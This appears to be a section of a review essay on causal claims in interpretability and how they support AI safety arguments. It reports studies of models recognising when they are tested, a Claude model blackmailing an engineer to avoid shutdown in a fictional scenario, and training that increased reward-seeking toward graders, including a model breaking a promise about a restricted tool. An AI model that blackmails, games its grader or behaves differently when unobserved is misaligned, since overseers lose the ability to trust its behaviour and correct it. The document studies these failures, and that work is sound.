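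Lin and Liu answer three objections to their disclosure rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering, so practical success is enough. They reply that researchers can avoid the rule by not making causal claims. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that the rule imposes no particular theory of causation, and that researchers would only have to state the assumptions their experiments already rely on. The third is that researchers would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu take this objection more seriously and ask reviewers to watch for the practice.

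Automated checking might not help much with pasted paragraphs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit gives explicit evidence for each item on a list. The tool could catch omissions with little effort, but a paper with well-written boilerplate might pass. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a standard that is harder to fake, in which researchers who claim to have found a mechanism would have to declare their assumptions and also pass evaluations that discriminate between mechanisms.

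No such standard is in general use yet. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write that the field still needs established reporting practices and that different methods use incompatible metrics.

### Causal wording in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about causal wording for much longer, and some journals have rules about it. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of risk-factor studies, *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it in observational studies.

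The largest audit by human readers suggests that avoiding causal words does little to make papers clearer. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 observational studies from 18 leading journals, with three reviewers assessing each study. In the main sentence linking an exposure to an outcome, 46% of abstracts used a form of "associate", and fewer than 1% used "cause". Yet the reviewers judged 52% of these sentences to imply causation moderately or strongly. More than half of the reviewers thought even the word "associate" carried some causal implication.

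About a third of the abstracts recommended an action. In 44.5% of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the sentence about the finding did. For example, an abstract might report that a habit is "associated with" heart disease and then advise patients to give it up. That advice implies that the habit causes heart disease, a claim the researchers never defended. Only 3.8% of the studies that the reviewers read in full presented a formal causal model.

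Haber and colleagues trained their reviewers and gave them detailed guidance, but the reviewers' agreement on how strongly a sentence implied causation was only 0.29, on the same scale as before. The language models in the interpretability audit agreed better (0.56), but their task was easier because the coding rules listed the verbs for each rung. Models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes.

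How an audit treats hedges also affects its count of causal claims in medicine. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, used a trained classifier on 91,933 abstracts and found causal claims in 31.7%. They counted "may reduce" as a correlational claim, whereas Joshi and colleagues' rules would ignore the "may". Because of this difference, their figures would not be comparable even if both audits had covered the same papers.

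*Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) is the closest medical parallel to comparing a paper's wording with its method. It examined 114 causal statements in diabetes guidelines and found that 27% were worded more strongly than any of the studies cited for them. Those statements may still be justified, because several studies can jointly support a stronger conclusion than any one of them.

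Haber and colleagues recommend that researchers state their estimand and whether it is causal, instead of policing word choice. This supports Lin and Liu's approach more than a list of approved verbs. But even researchers with causal questions often don't state them. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* reviewed 130 observational studies of causal questions. Although 82% chose variables to control for confounding, only 25% stated their causal aim and 31% showed a causal graph.

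### Is econometrics a good model?

Lin and Liu take their rule from econometrics, the branch of economics that uses statistics to estimate effects. An economist who claims that a policy raised employment normally explains early in the paper why the comparison isolates the policy's effect. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this habit, though not necessarily economists' methods. They acknowledge that economists still dispute one another's assumptions, but they think it is better to have those disputes in the open. In interpretability, researchers later discovered that unstated assumptions behind influential results on patching and sparse autoencoders could fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also holds up econometrics as an example, for its identification criteria, sensitivity analyses and robustness tests.

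Economists took decades to change their practice. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, used a language model to extract claims from 44,852 working papers. The average share of a paper's claims that rested on a recognised causal design, such as a randomised experiment, rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. Papers with more of these claims tended to receive more citations. Garg and Fetzer did not judge whether the claims were true, so the figures don't show that economists' conclusions became more accurate. They also don't show that disclosure caused the spread of causal designs.

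The main objection to the comparison is that economists and interpretability researchers face different problems. Economists who study job training have to compare different people, but interpretability researchers can rerun the same prompt and change only one attention head, so no confounder can explain a change in the output. Separate runs of a network also don't affect each other, whereas economists have to assume that training one person doesn't affect another's chance of finding work, which may be false if the two compete for the same jobs.

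For patching and ablation, then, two of the assumptions that worry economists most are true by design. Researchers still have to show that their variable represents what they say it does, and that no other variable would explain the results equally well. Probes only observe the network, so confounding remains a problem for them.

The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that no formal method can settle what a variable means. It borrows an example from epidemiology, where the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies how people's weight would change. A claim that an attention head makes a model "truthful" is just as indefinite, however precisely researchers can control the head. The essay recommends defining each variable in ordinary language, having a language model apply the definition, having people check a sample of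 the results, and then publishing the whole labelling procedure so that others can challenge it.

This would help with the third assumption in the invented abstract. People reading the prompts could notice that the harmful ones were also ruder, but they couldn't tell from the labels which property the heads respond to. To find out, the researchers would have to rerun the experiment with polite harmful prompts and rude harmless ones.

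Exact interventions don't guarantee uniqueness either. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that these interventions can miss causes when each is sufficient on its own, as with the two detectors in the OR model of refusal.

The differences from econometrics therefore justify changing the rule but not dropping it. Economists often state assumptions because they cannot test them, but interpretability researchers can test many of theirs by running the network again, for example with components removed together or later attention held fixed. When a test is that easy to run, listing the assumption is a poor substitute. Disclosure is most useful for assumptions that nobody can check completely, such as that no other combination of a thousand heads could produce the behaviour, or that the result will hold for jailbreaks nobody has written yet.

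## What can a causal finding support in an argument about AI safety?

A safety argument usually ends in a claim about what a model will do once people use it, but an experiment shows only what happened in the cases researchers tried. Getting from the experiment to the claim takes extra premises, and some are much harder to defend than others.

Take an invented case. Researchers suppress one internal direction in a language model. On 500 test prompts, the share of deceptive answers falls from 12% to 1%, or from 60 answers to 5. They might draw any of these conclusions:

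- The direction affects the answers to these prompts.
- Suppressing it will also reduce deception on new prompts.
- It is the model's representation of deception.
- Without it, the model would not deceive.
- The model is safe to deploy.

The experiment comes close to establishing that the direction affects these answers. The drop of 11 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.5, so chance can't explain it. The researchers still have to assume that they scored the answers correctly, without counting incoherent ones as honest, and that the effect is specific to this direction. They could check the second assumption by suppressing random directions of the same size.

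### When an effect carries over to new prompts

If the new prompts are a random sample from the same source as the old ones, the only difficulty is sampling error. Five deceptive answers in 500 are compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 2.3%. But users and researchers write different kinds of prompts, and the effect may depend on the kind.

Suppose that in 400 of the 500 prompts an operator has told the model to keep a secret, and in the other 100 the model has to report on its own mistakes.

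| Kind of prompt | Test prompts | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | Share of prompts in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | 400 | 52 (13%) | 0 (0%) | 10% |
| Reporting its own mistakes | 100 | 8 (8%) | 5 (5%) | 90% |

To predict the rate in use, we weight each kind by how common it is there:

P_use(deceptive | do(suppress)) = Σ P_test(deceptive | do(suppress), kind) × P_use(kind), summed over the kinds.

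The model would deceive in 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 8% = 8.5% of its answers without suppression, and in 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% with it. The intervention would therefore remove about half of the deception in use, compared with more than nine tenths in the test. This estimate is uncertain because a fall from 8 to 5 in 100 could easily be due to chance.

An effect is *transportable* when measuring it in one population, together with what is known about a second, is enough to determine it in the second. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability to state when their findings should transfer. The calculation above works only if every kind of prompt that occurs in use also occurs in the test, and the rates within each kind are the same in both. If real conversations are longer than test conversations and suppression works less well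 in long ones, the kinds have to be defined partly by conversation length.

Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by marking, on a causal graph, each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If the mix of prompts changes, the mark goes on the prompt, and reweighting the old results can correct for the change. Reweighting cannot give the new rate after the model is retrained, because the mark is then on the rule that produces the answer. The researchers have to run the experiment again or defend the assumption that retraining left this part of the rule unchanged.

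### From an effect to a safe model

Researchers have to rule out other things the direction could represent, such as playing a role, before they call it the model's representation of deception. Many test prompts for deception give the model a role, and a model that drops its role will often answer plainly. If the direction represents deception, suppressing it should stop lies the model tells outside any role, whereas if it represents playing a role, suppressing it should spoil a story in which an honest character has to stay in character.

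Five answers were still deceptive with the direction suppressed, so the claim that the model would not deceive without it is false. But on each prompt where suppression stopped the deception and a plain rerun would not have, the direction was necessary under this kind of suppression. Extending that finding to other prompts requires assuming that nothing else can take over the way the backup heads in GPT-2 did. If the developer keeps training the model with the direction suppressed, that assumption also has to cover whatever the model learns next.

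The conclusion that a model is safe to deploy depends on premises that no experiment on this direction could establish. Deception must be the danger that matters, the suppression must last and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, and the remaining rate of deception must be tolerable. At a rate of 1%, a model that gives a million answers a day gives 10,000 deceptive ones, which might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medical records. The argument also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

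### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers have good reason to doubt that assumption, and they have used internal interventions to examine it. The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025), internal features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

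Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from such features. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, says they also used directions computed from contrasting pairs of statements, such as one calling the scenario fiction and one calling it real. The model remarked much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, reports that misbehavior rose from 0% to roughly 8%. It concludes that the original tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness".

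The two numbers alone don't establish that conclusion. Suppression could have raised misbehaviour by making the model treat the scenario as real, or by damaging something else that restrains it. Suppressing the feature for AI safety could plausibly cause such damage, since a model that no longer represents what safety researchers object to might behave worse in real situations too. Google DeepMind itself calls side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. One useful control would be to suppress random features equally strongly. Another would be to apply the same suppression in situations the model already treats as real, where behaviour should not change if suppression works only by making the scenario seem real.

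The original score has a second explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios built much like its blackmail test, which brought the blackmail rate close to zero. This training could have taught the model to refuse in such scenarios, to recognise them, or both. The 8% is therefore not an estimate of misbehaviour in use, since it could be too low because the suppression was only partial, or too high because of side effects. It is still a good reason not to read the 0% as proof of good behaviour.

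In 2026 Anthropic began to measure awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both detecting and suppressing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that card, gives the detection rates for individual turns in behavioural audits. Only the internal signs indicated awareness in 6.5% of turns, only the text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Reading the text alone would miss almost all of the internally detected cases, but the internal method did not clearly detect awareness in about three quarters of the turns where the model expressed it, so the two methods may be measuring rather different things.

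These rates are also only associations, since a model can register that a scenario looks artificial without acting on it. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". For Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, Anthropic reported significant awareness of being tested or graded, which the model did not always put into words. A modest average effect could still include a large effect in the few scenarios where the stakes for the model look highest.

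### Training runs as experiments

Many safety arguments make claims about how a kind of training changes a model. Researchers can test such a claim directly by intervening on the training data, training copies of one model on different data and comparing them. Kutasov and colleagues did this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

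They started from Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehavior in three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The rates after different kinds of further training were as follows.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | about 3% |
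| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the 15% and 3% results. The assistant behaves well in every example in both datasets, so the difference can't come from the actions. Kutasov and colleagues generated the better answers with added instructions, which they deleted before training. They found similar results when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference either.

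The experiment shows that the better answers work better. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action, because the better answers differ in more than their reasons. The best instructions also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, which may have changed the tone and emphasis of everything it wrote. The advice data have the same problem. Skipping the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) raised misbehaviour to 19%, but rewriting changes the whole answer. A more direct test of the claim about reasons would be to delete only the explanations from the good answers, or to swap them for equally long explanations from other answers.

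The evidence about why the original models resorted to blackmail is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: safety training that accidentally encouraged it, a side effect of other training, and a gap in safety training that left the model to act as AIs do in the stories it had read. They favour the third. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, and training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour. But that training could have worked even if a gap in safety training had not caused the blackmail.

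One argument that training was not at fault is that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would then have made the problem worse, whereas it reduced the problem in the reported runs. But those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they don't rule out training in coding and other skills as a cause. Repeating the original training without the suspected parts would test this directly, but it would be expensive.

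In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Because the alignment training was identical, it can't explain the difference, and a developer can't infer what a model will value from its alignment examples alone.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not results on separate audits, whereas training on the advice data improved both. Their experiments mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence of generalization in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. For ten known failures, such as deception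 and sycophancy, the best training methods found by AI agents also worked on a benchmark held back from the search, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in December, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because a second deception benchmark still tests for deception, and is closer to the training than most situations a deployed model encounters. In transportability terms, Chen and colleagues have shown that the effect holds in some nearby populations, and anyone making a safety argument has to explain why it should hold in the others.

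### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Another question is whether training teaches a model to do what its developers want or to seek reward from its grader. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes in its abstract that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They form an equivalence class, so researchers need an intervention to tell them apart.

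Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, intervened on what the model believes. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

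grader gap = rate of the first style when the grader prefers it − rate of the first style when the other authority prefers it.

If the copies used that style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A single copy would not be enough, since it might adopt a style only because its documents mentioned it often or because it inferred that users like whatever graders like. With two copies, both styles appear in both sets of documents, and the user or developer explicitly wants the opposite of what the grader rewards.

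Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose leanings they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one the developer's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the authority each model was trained to flatter.

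They then applied it to several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early stages to late ones, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The same happened in tests of honesty. In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then can't finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

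At any one stage, the copies differed only in their documents, so the difference in their behaviour is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. The claim that reinforcement learning increased the effect rests on a before-and-after comparison within one run. The gaps between other authorities stayed flat, which is evidence against a general rise in obedience but doesn't rule it out. If later versions acted more strongly on everything in their documents, a gap that began slightly in the grader's favour would grow, while gaps near zero would stay near zero. Researchers could test for this by measuring how strongly each version follows a single authority that nobody contradicts. A second run with a different reward process would help show which part of the training matters.

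The finding also concerns only unfinished versions of one model, o3, and not the version that people used. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said that they had not explored much whether the technique works for other traits, such as sycophancy. Even so, the result undermines a common step in safety arguments. If a model is honest because it believes that graders reward honesty, a good score on an honesty test is little evidence of what it will do when it believes otherwise.

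### Incentives read from a diagram

Some safety arguments start from a causal graph drawn without an experiment. Tom Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decision and its utility. Suppose a system chooses which posts to show people, and its reward is the number of clicks. The posts affect people's opinions, which affect what they click on. Because of this path, the system may have an incentive to change people's opinions. If no such path exists, it has no such incentive.

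A designer can use a causal finding to remove a system's incentive to change readers' opinions. Suppose a neutral post would get 50 clicks, and a provocative one would get 60 because it makes readers angrier. A system rewarded for actual clicks picks the provocative post. The designer could instead reward the clicks predicted by a fixed model of readers' original opinions. If that model predicts 50 clicks for the neutral post and 45 for the provocative one, the system picks the neutral post, because changing readers' opinions no longer affects its reward.

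The conclusion about incentives is a theorem about the diagram, so applying it to the real system requires evidence that the diagram is correct. For some arrows that evidence can be very good, because engineers wrote the code that calculates the reward and can see what goes into it. Other arrows depend on what happens outside the code. If the company refits its model of readers every week, last week's provocative posts shape this week's predictions, and the diagram again needs a path through readers' opinions. The company could test for this path by showing randomly chosen readers different posts and checking whether the system's later rewards differ.

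The argument also assumes that the trained system pursues the utility in the diagram. An ideal maximiser would, but training may produce a system that pursues something else. The results on o3 suggest one way this could happen, since late versions followed what they *believed* the grader rewarded. A diagram that shows only the reward in the code leaves out the variable that drives such a model's behaviour.

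### Is success on a test task enough?

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that researchers need a correct account of the mechanism. Their team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a *proxy task* on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first.

Their main evidence is their own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these reconstruct a network's activations, but in hindsight could not say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, the best way to suppress test awareness was to use a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting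 prompts.

They also see the danger in their approach. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark where every lie comes with one, yet miss a liar who never writes one. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, objects that this advice doesn't explain how anyone would notice when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. Barez and colleagues list proxy fidelity among the field's open problems.

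Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can be used to work out when success on a proxy should carry over. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, a good proxy task has to include cases in which the explanations that would fail elsewhere also fail in the test. For the lie detector, these cases are lies without admissions, and admissions in fiction where nobody is lying. The detector can pass such a test without anyone knowing how it works. The two groups therefore disagree less than it first appears, particularly as Nanda and colleagues accept a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism as a proxy task.

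Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the goal of full understanding on the grounds that developers who know why a method works can better predict which changes will break it, whereas someone who fixed a program by flipping settings at random can't tell when the fault will return. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he can think of. A commenter on the post adds that even one fully reliable answer about a network would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in it invalidates that answer. So a safety argument about a frontier model can't yet rely on full understanding, however useful it would be.

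For some purposes, success on a proxy is enough. A company that uses a monitor to flag suspicious conversations can have people check a random sample of all conversations every week. Because the sample comes from the same conversations the monitor screens, the checks would reveal a decline in its performance while there was still time to replace it. Proxy tasks are also a sensible way to choose between methods and find problems. If a model sabotages research in one realistic test, its developer can hold back the release without knowing which component was responsible. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has similarly moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work that might help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

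An argument that a model will *not* do something depends most on cases that nobody can sample at random. For example, a developer may want to claim that its next model won't sabotage research when the model is confident that nobody is watching. A test the model recognises doesn't show what it would do unobserved, and the next model may not work like the present one. The developer therefore needs a reason to expect the test results to hold outside the tests, and that reason will be a claim about why the model behaves well. The claim needs just enough detail to distinguish a model that is honest from one that is honest only when it expects a grader, as Højmark and colleagues' experiment did for one training run.
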